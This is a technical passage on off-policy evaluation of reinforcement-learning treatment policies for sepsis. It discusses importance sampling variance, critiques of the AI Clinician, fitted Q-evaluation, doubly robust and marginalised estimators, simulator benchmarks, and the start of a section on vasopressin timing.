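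V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · wᵢ,₁:ₜ · rᵢ,ₜ

Here wᵢ,₁:ₜ is the product of patient i's first t ratios. The later ratios have an expected value of 1, so leaving them out removes noise without adding bias. As with single decisions, the weighted versions divide by the sum of the weights instead of n.

Rawat works through a log of 12 trajectories, each with four decisions to keep or replace an engine. A coin toss determined each logged decision. The target policy keeps low-mileage engines and replaces high-mileage ones, so each ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 if the logged decision matches the policy and 0 if it does not. Only one trajectory matches at all four steps. Its weight is 2⁴ = 16 and its discounted total reward is 2.224, so trajectory importance sampling gives 16 × 2.224 / 12 = 2.97. The weighted version gives 2.224, the discounted total reward of that single trajectory. Per-decision importance sampling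 also uses the first reward of four other trajectories and gives 1.84. The true value is 2.05.

Per-decision weighting does not reduce the variance for the AI Clinician, because the only nonzero reward comes at the last step, where it is multiplied by the full product of ratios.

### How the variance grows

The weights average 1 over many trajectories, so their variance is E[w²] − 1. For one step in state s, the expected square of the ratio is

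E[ρ² | s] = Σₐ π(a | s)² / μ(a | s)

where ρ is the ratio for that step. This equals 1 if the two policies agree exactly and is greater than 1 otherwise. In the engine example it is 1²/0.5 = 2 at every step, so after T steps the variance is 2ᵀ − 1. That makes 3 after two decisions and 1,023 after ten. In 21 of Rawat's 40 simulated logs with ten decisions, no trajectory agreed with the target policy throughout, and weighted importance sampling could not give an estimate at all.

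The variance also grows exponentially for policies that never rule out an action. Rawat's other example is a simulated programme of home visits to families at five levels of need. For families at the second-highest level, the behaviour policy makes a visit half the time and the target policy nine times in ten. The expected squared ratio is 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64. Averaged over the states that families pass through, each extra decision multiplies the variance by about 1.43. The table gives the exact variances and the number of trajectories needed for an effective sample size of about 100.

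| Decisions | Variance of the weights | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 380 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 1,540 |
| 16 | 256 | 25,700 |
| 32 | 73,000 | 7.3 million |
| 64 | 5.8 billion | 580 billion |

The problem may not show up in the data. When Rawat estimated the same variances from 100,000 simulated trajectories, the estimate for 64 decisions was lower than for 32, although the true variance cannot fall as decisions are added. Nearly all the variance comes from trajectories so rare that none appeared among the 100,000. A bootstrap confidence interval has the same limitation, because resampling cannot produce a kind of patient that is missing from the data. An interval may look narrow only because the few trajectories with large weights had similar outcomes.

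Weighted importance sampling hides some of this variance. With 500 families and 64 decisions, Rawat found typical errors of 285% of the true value for trajectory importance sampling, 206% for the per-decision version and 29% for a weighted version. The weighted estimate always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes, but its accuracy still depends on whether the few trajectories that dominate it resemble the rest.

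Variance need not grow very large if the two policies differ at only a few steps, because the ratios at the other steps are close to 1. The AI Clinician is a much harder case because it recommends only one dose combination in each state, so a single disagreement gives the whole trajectory a weight of zero. If doctors have an independent 80% chance of agreeing with such a policy at each of 20 steps, only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of trajectories keep a nonzero weight. Agreement with the AI Clinician was well below 80%. In eRI, patients received a fluid dose within 10 ml an hour or 10% of its recommendation only about 36% of the time.

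### Twenty-five patients

Gottesman and colleagues tested these methods on sepsis records. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who all worked on the AI Clinician, were co-authors. The team learned its own policy using 19,275 patients from the same Boston database, 750 states and the same kind of dose levels. They randomly split the patients into training and test sets 50 times and applied several estimators to each test set.

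Each test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Gottesman's team called this count the effective sample size. The usual formula also accounts for unequal weights, so it would give 25 only if all those weights were equal, and a smaller number otherwise. If trajectories in eRI matched the AI Clinician at the same rate, about 500 of its 79,073 admissions would have a weight above zero.

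The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for all patients. A short stay has fewer steps at which the clinicians' treatment can differ from the policy's. At 80% agreement per step, a four-step stay has a 41% chance of matching the policy at every step, and a 13-step stay has only a 5% chance. In theory, the long trajectories that do match get larger weights to make up for the missing ones, but with so few matches, there may be no long ones to weight.

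The team also tested a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state, which is as close to their practice as a policy with one action per state can be. Even so, only 167 of the 3,855 patients had treatment that matched the policy at every step, with an average stay of six steps.

The unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The weighted ones stayed within a realistic range, but a doubly robust version suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors, while a version without an outcome model did not. The outcome model on its own gave the policy a value of up to about 70, which is implausible because, at the average length of stay, a value of about 50 already means that nobody dies.

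### Why never treating anybody looks good

The version without an outcome model gave the top rank to never treating anybody. This can happen even when overlap technically holds. For example, suppose 1,000 patients each go through four decisions.

| Patients | Number | Untreated at all four steps | Survival under doctors' care | Survival if never treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild sepsis | 800 | 1 in 2 | 95% | 95% |
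| Severe sepsis | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 20% |

Under the doctors' policy, 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% of patients survive. If the doctors never treated anyone, survival would fall to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%.

To evaluate the policy of never treating, the analyst gives a weight of zero to everyone who received either drug at any step. That leaves about 400 patients with mild sepsis, each with a weight of 2. The chance that any of the 200 severely ill patients went untreated throughout is 2%, so usually none of them remains. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the remaining weights, which then includes only patients with mild sepsis. The estimate is therefore their survival rate, (2 × 380) / 800 = 95%, which makes the worst policy appear seven percentage points better than the doctors.

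In the rare datasets with exactly one severely ill patient who went untreated, that patient has a weight of 10,000. The estimate is then about 7% if the patient died and more than 99% if the patient survived. The method would give the right answer with infinitely many patients, but with 1,000 the estimate will almost never be near 80%.

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) warn of the same selection effect in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*. They therefore put their off-policy estimates in a supplement and argued for their own sepsis policy mainly from physiology and medical knowledge. They did not claim that the policy would improve outcomes.

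### Mortality plots that flatter any policy

The other evidence for the AI Clinician was a plot of mortality against the difference between the doses given and the doses recommended. Gottesman's team had tried this kind of plot and found that it looked equally good for random treatment and for no treatment, because of how the team divided the doses into levels.

The four levels above zero each contain a quarter of the non-zero doses doctors gave. Most of those doses were small and a few were very large, so the typical dose in the lower three levels is close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless a policy recommends the highest level, the gap is roughly the dose the patient received. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who die more often, so mortality rises with the gap whatever the policy recommends.

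Komorowski's team later acknowledged another problem with averaging. They had averaged each patient's gap over the whole stay, so a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as having been treated exactly as advised. Adding up the absolute differences instead gave different results.

### The critique by Jeter and colleagues, and the reply

Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician in 2019. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues answered it at length the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

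The most serious objection was that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of Jeter's repetitions. It did so because its estimate selected healthier patients, and Jeter's team argued that the same selection inflated the AI Clinician's score. Komorowski's team agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs covers only the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way. They argued that if it did, it would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave.

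This shows the two policies are different, but it does not make the estimate reliable. A policy can recommend a lot of treatment and still match mainly short or mild cases, as the 25 patients in the earlier stress test suggest. If the method can rank an obviously dangerous policy above the doctors, a high score from it is weak evidence for any other policy.

Komorowski's team also defended the safety of the individual recommendations, noting that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less. A sequence of actions can also be rare even when no single step is rare. If doctors took the recommended action half the time at every step, only about 1 in 8,000 stays of 13 steps would match the recommendations throughout.

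When Jeter's team asked how well the model of patients' transitions fitted the data, Komorowski's team simulated 2.5 million trajectories under the doctors' policy. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records, and an average length of 14.5 steps, compared with 14.4. This is a good fit, but it tests the model on the doctors' usual choices. The AI Clinician's value depends on the model's accuracy for the actions that the AI Clinician prefers, which this comparison does not establish.

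Some of the criticism was misplaced. Jeter's team had used their own model and 5,366 patients, all of whom received both drugs. Komorowski's team objected that this was not a replication and that it left out one of the hardest decisions in sepsis, whether to start a drug at all. They also rejected conclusions drawn from a single patient whose blood pressure had stayed very low for more than ten hours with little change in treatment. They conceded that the four-hour steps were coarse and called them a compromise with the available data. They described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

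Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, came closer to a replication by rebuilding the AI Clinician with its original code. They repeated the weighted importance sampling 100 times on the Boston test patients. Both the AI Clinician and a policy of giving no drugs appeared to do better than the doctors, and giving no drugs appeared to do best. So the result that Jeter's team reported does not depend on their unusual choice of patients.

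### Estimating what doctors would have done

Nobody knows the doctors' probability of choosing each dose, so analysts have to estimate it with a model that predicts the dose from the patient's state or history. The model needs to be well calibrated, not just correct about the most likely dose, because the weights are calculated from its probabilities.

Small errors in the model's probabilities multiply across steps. If the model overstates every probability by 10%, the weight is too small by a factor of 1.1⁴ = 1.46 for a patient with four steps and 1.1¹³ = 3.45 for a patient with 13. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes an error that is the same factor for every patient, but this error depends on the length of stay, so patients who stay for four steps would count 2.4 times as much as they should relative to those who stay for 13.

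Matsson and Johansson compared several models of the Boston doctors' behaviour. A logistic regression predicted the dose combination correctly 38% of the time and had the worst calibration. A random forest and two neural networks were right 61% to 62% of the time. These three models gave similar values for the AI Clinician, but the regression gave a different one, so the choice of model alone can change the result.

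They then used a sepsis simulator, in which the true probabilities are known. The ratio between the estimated and true weights drifted further from 1 as trajectories got longer. One test used a neural network as the behaviour model, trajectories of 15 steps, and rewards of +1 for survival and −1 for death. The estimated value was wrong by 0.40 on average, which is equivalent to misjudging the survival rate by 20 percentage points. Some of this error comes from the variance of the weights rather than the behaviour model.

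Rawat isolates the effect of a wrong behaviour model in the home-visit programme, with 500 families and 16 decisions. The average error of per-decision importance sampling was −0.06 with the true probabilities, which is within chance of zero, and +79 with deliberately wrong ones. A doubly robust estimator with a correct outcome model removed nearly all of this bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by 6.4, compared with 0.76 when the probabilities were also right.

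To let doctors inspect the problem, Matsson and Johansson also used a model that predicts treatment by comparing each patient with ten real patients from the records, called prototypes. One prototype was a relatively healthy patient of a kind doctors usually left untreated. The AI Clinician recommended fluids for such patients, so the few who had received fluids got large weights. For two other prototypes, the AI Clinician recommended a moderate amount of fluid with a low dose of vasopressor. According to the model, doctors never gave such patients this combination, so reweighting the records cannot show how it would affect them.

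The records omit some reasons for the doctors' choices. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that their learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, whereas doctors gave them only about 40% of the time on average, and much less often in the last ten hours. They note that families and doctors often decide together to stop extraordinary treatment, and that their data did not include these decisions. The records would then show patients dying without vasopressors, and an algorithm could attribute their deaths to the lack of the drugs. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) raise the related concern in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence* that models trained on past records treat every death as a failure, even when doctors had correctly recognised that a patient was dying.

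### Checking the weights for balance

Medical statisticians often check their weights by testing for covariate balance. If the weights are right, then after weighting, patients who received different treatments should look alike on average in everything recorded before treatment. A remaining difference in blood pressure, for example, suggests that the model of treatment is wrong. Passing the check does not prove that the weights are right, because it compares only recorded characteristics.

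Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied it to the Boston sepsis data with the usual 25 dose combinations and up to 18 steps. They compared groups of patients who had received different dose sequences. On the test patients, weighting improved the typical balance for only the first two steps. After that, the weighted groups resembled each other less than the unweighted ones.

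One reason is that there are 625 possible sequences after two steps and 390,625 after four, far more than the number of patients, so most groups are tiny or empty. When the team considered only the five levels of fluid, weighting improved balance for the first four steps. Training the behaviour model on shorter trajectories also sometimes helped. With fluids alone and a limit of five steps, balance improved at every step.

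Capping the weights or dividing by their sum, the two standard remedies for high variance, made the balance look misleadingly acceptable for much longer. After enough steps, every weight reaches the cap, so all patients count equally and the comparison is the same as an unweighted one. Dividing by the sum has a similar effect when a sequence has only one patient left, because that patient's weight cancels.

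Spear and colleagues conclude that either the published sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the existing check cannot assess decisions over such long periods. Their results do not show which, because some weights at the later steps were so large that their variances were too big for the computer to store, and noise of that size can create imbalance even when the behaviour model is correct. In either case, the check does not support weights that cover a full 18 steps.

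### Tests with doctors

Better weights and more records cannot replace a test in which the policy influences care. When the AI Clinician was published, Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the team planned to trial it in British hospitals. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) describes an experiment that used the AI Clinician's advice in 24 patient scenarios taken from the Boston records. Experts picked 12 of the scenarios to vary how closely the AI Clinician agreed with the original doctors. For example, both recommended doses were similar to the doctors' in three scenarios, and only the vasopressor dose was similar in another three.

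Such an experiment can measure whether the advice changes what doctors prescribe, but not whether the new prescriptions would save lives, because the patients in the scenarios had already been treated between 2001 and 2012.

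## Simulated sepsis patients and estimators that use a fitted value function

Nobody knows how many of the Boston sepsis patients would have survived under the AI Clinician, so nobody can check which estimate of its value was closest. In a simulator, however, a researcher can calculate the true value of any policy. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated sepsis patients to test how well several estimators ranked 96 policies.

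The order matters because researchers rarely train just one policy. Changing settings such as the size of a neural network or the length of its training produces different policies, and researchers have to choose among them. Developers of prediction models choose the version that predicts best on held-out data. Held-out hospital records don't show the outcomes of a new policy, so researchers have to use an off-policy estimate instead. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* notes that there is still no standard way to choose these settings when a policy is learned from records alone.

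### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates a function Q(s, a), the expected total future reward of a patient in state s who gets action a now and whose later treatment follows the target policy. It works on transitions, each consisting of a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r and the next state s′:

1. Start with Q₀(s, a) = 0 for every state and action.
2. For each transition, compute the target y = r + γ · Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) · Qₕ₋₁(s′, a′).
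3. Fit a regression that predicts y from s and a, and call it Qₕ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until h reaches a chosen number H.

The policy's estimated value is the average of Σₐ π(a | s₁) · Q_H(s₁, a) over the patients' first states s₁. Each round extends the horizon by one decision, so H should be about as large as the number of decisions in a long stay.

An invented log of 800 patients shows two rounds. A coin toss decides whether each patient gets a drug on arrival, and another decides again on the second day. The reward is 1 for survival, with no discounting. Of the 400 patients who got the drug on arrival, 300 were better on the second day and 100 were worse. Of the 400 who did not, 100 were better and 300 were worse. Their survival then depended on the second decision:

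| State on the second day | Survived with the drug | Survived without it |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 160 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Worse | 120 of 200 | 60 of 200 |

The target policy gives everyone the drug on arrival and repeats it only for patients who are worse. In the first round, each regression target is just the immediate reward, so the regression estimates survival rates for the second day, including 0.9 for better patients without the drug and 0.6 for worse patients with it. Arrival earns no reward, so its values are still zero.

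In the second round, the target for each arrival is 0.9 if the patient was better the next day and 0.6 if worse, regardless of the treatment the patient then received. Among patients who got the drug on arrival, the average target is (300 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.825, which is the estimated value of the policy.

Weighting whole trajectories would have used only the 200 patients whose treatment matched the policy on both days. FQE uses all 400 who got the drug on arrival, and it learns about the second day partly from patients who did not get the drug on arrival. It also needs no model of the doctors' behaviour.

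In exchange, FQE makes a stronger assumption about the state. Suppose the second-day drug saved 105 of the 150 worse patients who had gone without it on arrival, but only 15 of the 50 who had already had it. The total is still 120 of 200, so FQE still gives 0.825. But under the target policy every patient who gets worse has already had the drug, so the true value is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Adding the first treatment to the state would correct the error. FQE also assumes that the regression can represent the true Q-function. Where overlap fails, the regression still returns a guessed value for a treatment that nobody received.

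### Why the learner's own values are too high

Tang and Wiens produced their policies with fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that differs from FQE only in its target:

y = r + γ · maxₐ′ Qₕ₋₁(s′, a′)

The learned policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state. Estimating the policy's value from the same function requires no further work, but the estimate is usually too high.

Suppose a patient's true chance of survival is 0.6 under either of two treatments, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The larger estimate is 0.7 three times in four and 0.5 otherwise, so it averages 0.65. With eight equally good treatments, it averages almost 0.70. The algorithm picks the treatment with the highest estimate and counts that estimate's error as part of the policy's value. The next round passes this excess back to the previous decision, where taking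 another maximum adds to it.

Running FQE on other patients avoids the problem, because the policy is fixed before the new errors arise. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) follows this practice. It fits new FQE models for each policy, separate from the function that helped choose the treatments, and averages three of them to reduce the effect of their random starting points.

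A researcher who picks the best of 96 policies by FQE and reports its FQE score introduces a milder form of the same bias. That score is probably too high, so the policy's value should be estimated on a third set of patients.

### A doubly robust estimator for many decisions

Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the doubly robust estimator to series of decisions. They treated each step as a separate single decision whose reward includes everything that follows. The calculation for one patient starts at the last step and works backwards:

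Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · ( rₜ + γ · Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) )

Here ρₜ is the ratio π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ), Q̂ is a fitted Q-function, V̂(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q̂(s, a), and D is zero after the last step. The policy's estimated value is the average of D₁ over all patients. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

In the invented log, every ratio is 2 if the treatment matched the policy and 0 if it did not. For a patient who got the drug on arrival, became worse, got it again and survived, the second step gives 0.6 + 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.4, and the first gives 0.825 + 2 × (1.4 − 0.825) = 1.975. If the patient had died, the result would have been −2.025. A patient who did not get the drug on arrival contributes 0.825. In the version of the log where the drug works less well the second time, the weights correct the error in the FQE estimate, and the average over all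 800 patients is 0.75.

If the behaviour probabilities are known, the estimator is unbiased no matter how poor Q̂ is, as long as Q̂ and the policy come from different data than the average does. If the analyst has to estimate the probabilities, either those estimates or Q̂ must be correct.

The individual results range widely, from 1.975 to −2.625 for a patient who got the drug on arrival, improved, went without it on the second day and died. As with single decisions, the weights multiply the noise in how patients respond, and Jiang and Li show that the variance can be large even when Q̂ is perfect. They also show that their estimator can reach the lowest variance possible for an unbiased estimator when no state shorter than the full history can be justified. Reducing the variance much further requires more assumptions or some bias.

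*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced two estimators that allow some bias. The weighted doubly robust estimator divides the cumulative weights by their average, as weighted importance sampling does. The other, MAGIC, blends estimates that use weights for the first part of a trajectory and a fitted model for the rest. In the paper's experiments, the new estimators often beat a fitted model alone, frequently by orders of magnitude. Many researchers came to expect that such hybrids would usually perform best.

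### Weighting states instead of histories

Marginalised importance sampling reduces the variance by assuming that the state contains everything relevant to the future. If so, how a patient reached a state doesn't matter, and the analyst only has to correct for how often patients are in it. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, weight each reward by

w(s) · π(a | s) / μ(a | s), where w(s) = d_π(s) / d_μ(s)

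and d_π(s) and d_μ(s) are the shares of time spent in state s under the target policy and the behaviour policy.

On the second day of the invented log, half the patients are better and half are worse. Under the target policy, 75% would be better and 25% worse, so w is 1.5 for the better patients and 0.5 for the worse ones. Multiplying by 2 for a matching treatment gives weights of 3 and 1. The estimate is (3 × 180 + 1 × 120) / 800 = 0.825, the same as FQE's, and it is wrong in the same way if the first treatment affects how well the second works. The effective sample size is 320, compared with 200 for trajectory weights.

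The gain grows with the number of decisions. Liu and colleagues give the example of a circle of states in which one policy mostly moves clockwise and the other mostly anticlockwise. Each policy visits every state equally often, so w = 1 everywhere. If each policy moves in its preferred direction 80% of the time, the weights for single moves have a variance of 2.25, however long the process runs. The product of the ratios over ten moves has a variance of about 131,000.

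The analyst does not know w in advance, but can estimate it from a balance condition. In the long run, the weight flowing into each state must equal the weight of the state itself. Liu and colleagues express this as

E[ ( w(s) · π(a | s) / μ(a | s) − w(s′) ) · f(s′) ] = 0

for every function f of the next state. They look for the w whose largest violation, over a broad set of functions f, is as small as possible. The result depends on that set being rich enough and on the behaviour policy's probabilities being right. The behaviour policy must also reach every state that the target policy visits. This form describes a process that never ends. Discounting adds a term for the patients' first states, and hospital stays need an artificial final state with no further reward.

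### The simulated patients

Tang and Wiens adapted a simulator in which each patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), and one in five has diabetes. At each step the policy turns antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off, so there are eight possible actions. Each treatment's effects occur with fixed probabilities. For example, a vasopressor brings low blood pressure back to normal 70% of the time in patients without diabetes and 50% of the time in patients with diabetes, and it may also raise glucose in those with diabetes.

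A patient goes home when all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and dies when three or more are abnormal. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death. There are 1,440 possible states, counting current treatments.

The team generated 10,000 patients for training and another 10,000 for validation, choosing treatments at random and stopping each stay after 20 steps. They trained 96 policies, varying the neural network's size, its learning rate and the number of training rounds. They then scored each policy on the validation patients. The true values came from the simulator's probabilities. They repeated the procedure ten times.

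One of the methods tested was an approximate model. The analyst fits a small simulator to the records and runs the policy in it. The simulator has one model for how the patient's state changes and another for the reward. Errors in predicting one step carry over into the next.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

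| Method | Rank correlation | Pattern in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 | Closest to the true values |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | Spread over almost the whole range from −1 to 1, even for good policies |
| Approximate model | 0.66 | Close to 0 for almost every policy |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 | Sometimes chose a poor policy |
| The learner's own Q-values | Below 0.3 | Almost no trend |

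The approximate model shows that a method can rank policies fairly well and still be useless for estimating their values. A hospital needs a policy's value as well as its rank to tell whether it is better than current practice.

Weighted importance sampling is noisy because few patients' treatment matches a given policy throughout. With eight actions chosen at random, a four-step stay matches at every step once in 4,096 times, or about twice in 10,000 patients. For this method, Tang and Wiens softened each policy so that it took its preferred action 99% of the time and one of the other seven otherwise. The softening keeps every patient in the calculation, but a patient with one mismatch gets about 1/700 of the weight of one with no mismatches and the same length of stay. Even so, the scores separated policies with positive true values from those with negative ones, which explains the fairly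 high correlation.

The doubly robust method did worse than either of the two methods it combines. Tang and Wiens suggest several likely reasons, including limited data, chance in the patients' responses and the need to estimate the behaviour policy. They also measured regret, the difference in true value between the best of the 96 policies and the one an estimator scored highest. The doubly robust method's regret sometimes exceeded 0.5, a quarter of the difference in value between every patient dying and every patient surviving. Each estimator's top five policies nearly always included one close to the best, but this was not true when policies were ranked by the learner's own values.

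The learner's training error did no better than its Q-values. This error measures how far Q is from its own targets, and it can be small even when Q is useless. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, a function that predicts the same outcome for every patient has zero error at every step except the last.

### Settings, cost and selection in two stages

The estimators have their own settings, and the best ones can't be identified from the records. Weighted importance sampling did best when the softened policy departed from its preferred action 10% of the time. Much less softening left too few patients counting toward the estimate, while much more moved the policy too far from the original. FQE gave stable results with ten or more rounds. In a separate test that varied only the length of training, 20 rounds were best, perhaps because regression errors build up in longer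 runs.

FQE generally improved with more validation patients. The results were slightly worse when the validation data came from a nearly optimal policy that acted at random only 10% of the time, because such data contain few examples of other treatments. Real doctors also repeat their usual choices, so hospital records are closer to this harder case.

FQE takes a lot of computation because it needs a new series of regressions for each policy, and the regressions in a series must run one after another. In this test, 96 policies with 20 regressions each required 1,920. Weighted importance sampling needs only one model of the behaviour policy, however many policies there are to score. Tang and Wiens therefore propose scoring all the policies by weighted importance sampling first, then running FQE only on the best 24, which cuts the number of regressions to 480. In the test, the policy chosen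 this way was about as good as with FQE alone, and sometimes better. The first stage became unreliable with only 500 validation patients, but 1,000 were enough.

By Tang and Wiens's formula, if the first stage kept 24 of the 96 policies at random, it would retain at least one of the best five 77% of the time, and if it kept 48, it would do so 97% of the time. Weighted importance sampling therefore only has to be better than chance, not accurate, to produce the savings.

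### When each kind of estimator wins

A single simulator might suit FQE better than other methods. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods in thousands of experiments across eight environments, from small graphs to an Atari driving game. No method was consistently best. MAGIC combined with FQE came within 10% of the best performer in 30% of conditions, FQE alone in 24%, the state-weighting method of Liu and colleagues in 19%, and the best form of importance sampling in 5%.

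Much of the difference comes from the test conditions. Methods that rely on a fitted Q-function or model did well when data were scarce, the two policies differed greatly, outcomes were random or the behaviour policy was hard to estimate. Hybrids did better when data were plentiful or the fitted model was badly wrong, as when the researchers hid part of the state. Importance sampling was competitive only for short series of decisions and similar policies. The difference between policies could matter more than the number of decisions. In one comparison, a longer series made the error ten times larger, while a comparable increase in the difference between policies made it a hundred times larger.

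These findings fit the sepsis test, where outcomes were random and the learned policies differed greatly from the random treatment in the data. They give less guidance for a hospital, where not knowing doctors' probabilities of choosing each treatment counts against hybrids, but incomplete records of the patient's state also count against FQE.

Tang and Wiens mention that FQE also gave the best results in DOPE, a benchmark of simulated control tasks. DOPE scores methods by their errors, rank correlations and regret, according to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). But *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) reports that a newer kind of fitted simulator, the energy-based transition model, significantly outperforms earlier methods on DOPE. Approximate models may therefore have done poorly in the older tests more because of the models available then than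 because of the approach itself.

FQE can fail badly. In the *NeoRL* (2021) benchmark, its estimates tended to become extremely large. On one simulated walking task with low-quality data, the policy that FQE ranked first had a true score of 0.057, while the average candidate scored 0.324. Tang and Wiens had limited their targets to the range of possible rewards, which prevents such runaway estimates but does not guarantee a good ranking.

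*DT²* (2026) defends using FQE to compare policies because its biases tend to cancel when one estimate is subtracted from another. This works if the two estimates have similar biases, but fails if one policy stays close to the doctors' practice and the other often recommends treatments for which there are few records.

A newer variant estimates the whole distribution of total rewards instead of only the average. In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the regression in FQE with one that predicts any quantile, such as the total reward that 10% of patients fall below. They prove that this requires no larger sample than estimating the average alone, and in their experiments it also estimated the average more accurately. A doctor could use the distribution to tell a policy that helps everyone a little from one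 that helps most patients and harms a few.

Hybrids have shown little advantage in recent tests on single decisions. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), two hybrids that tune themselves to the data ended up behaving like the simpler methods they were built from. *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark for debt collection, includes a case in which the doubly robust estimator reduces to plain importance sampling whatever outcome model it uses. The same thing happens with the kidney stone data if the analyst estimates the surgeons' probabilities by counting operations within each stone size. Any outcome model based on size and operation then cancels out of the doubly robust formula, so the estimate for open surgery is always 83.3% and the model adds no second layer of protection.

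### From the simulator to the hospital

Off-policy evaluation is much easier in the simulator than with hospital records. The simulated patients have no missing measurements, the state contains everything that affects the outcome, and random treatment ensures overlap and rules out confounding. Tang and Wiens acknowledge most of these limits and describe the simulator's physiology as crude. FQE's correlation of 0.89 depends on a complete state, which hospital records lack. Nanayakkara and colleagues also warn of a selection effect that makes withholding treatment look good in hospital records, and random treatment keeps this effect from appearing in the simulated data.

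A simulator can still rule methods out. The learner's own Q-values failed with complete data and 10,000 validation patients, and there is no reason to expect them to do better with worse data. Success in a simulator is weaker evidence, but researchers can strengthen it by adding the difficulties of hospital data one at a time and measuring how much each one worsens the estimates, as Voloshin and colleagues did when they hid part of the state. They did not test confounding by unrecorded variables, which they list as a problem for future work.

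Another response is to build more realistic simulators. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) object that earlier medical simulators fix the time between decisions, whereas doctors measure and treat at irregular intervals. Their sepsis simulator combines equations for physiology with a neural network fitted to the Boston records, and it can predict a patient's state after any length of time. This makes the timing more realistic, but a simulator fitted to hospital records can also reproduce their confounding. If sicker patients got more vasopressor for reasons missing from the data, the simulated drug may appear harmful. An estimator could then match a policy's value in the simulator perfectly and still be wrong about its value in the hospital. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) says that EpiCare, another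 simulator of treatment over time, is no substitute for clinical validation.

Researchers who work directly on records often compare several estimators. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports estimates from an approximate model, FQE, weighted importance sampling and the weighted doubly robust estimator. The last combines FQE's values with importance weights, so the four are not independent checks. The differences between policies can also be tiny. In *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025), the three best policies under one choice of rewards scored 0.909, 0.911 and 0.912 by weighted importance sampling, and a policy that imitated the doctors scored 0.904. Nobody can tell from the records whether that order is right.

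Holding back some patients for a final test helps catch chance errors. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) chose among sepsis policies by weighted importance sampling, considering only those with an effective sample size of at least 200. Scores on the validation and test patients largely agreed. But both groups came from the same hospital records, so any hidden confounding would have affected both scores alike.

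Learned policies are rarely tested outside historical records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviewed 50 healthcare studies, published between 2016 and 2026, that learned policies from past data. Three tested their policies in a prospective trial with people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical records alone.

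## When to start vasopressin in septic shock

In 2025, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues published *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS) in JAMA. The study examined when doctors should give the drug vasopressin to patients with septic shock, the form of sepsis in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Its treatment rule was based entirely on past records, and off-policy evaluation was a main part of the evidence.

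Doctors first treat septic shock with norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor. International guidelines suggest adding a second, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays too low, but do not specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add it. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual range at 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). No randomised trial had settled the question when OVISS appeared, and practice varied widely. Doctors gave vasopressin to about a fifth of the patients in one of the study's databases and to almost half in another.

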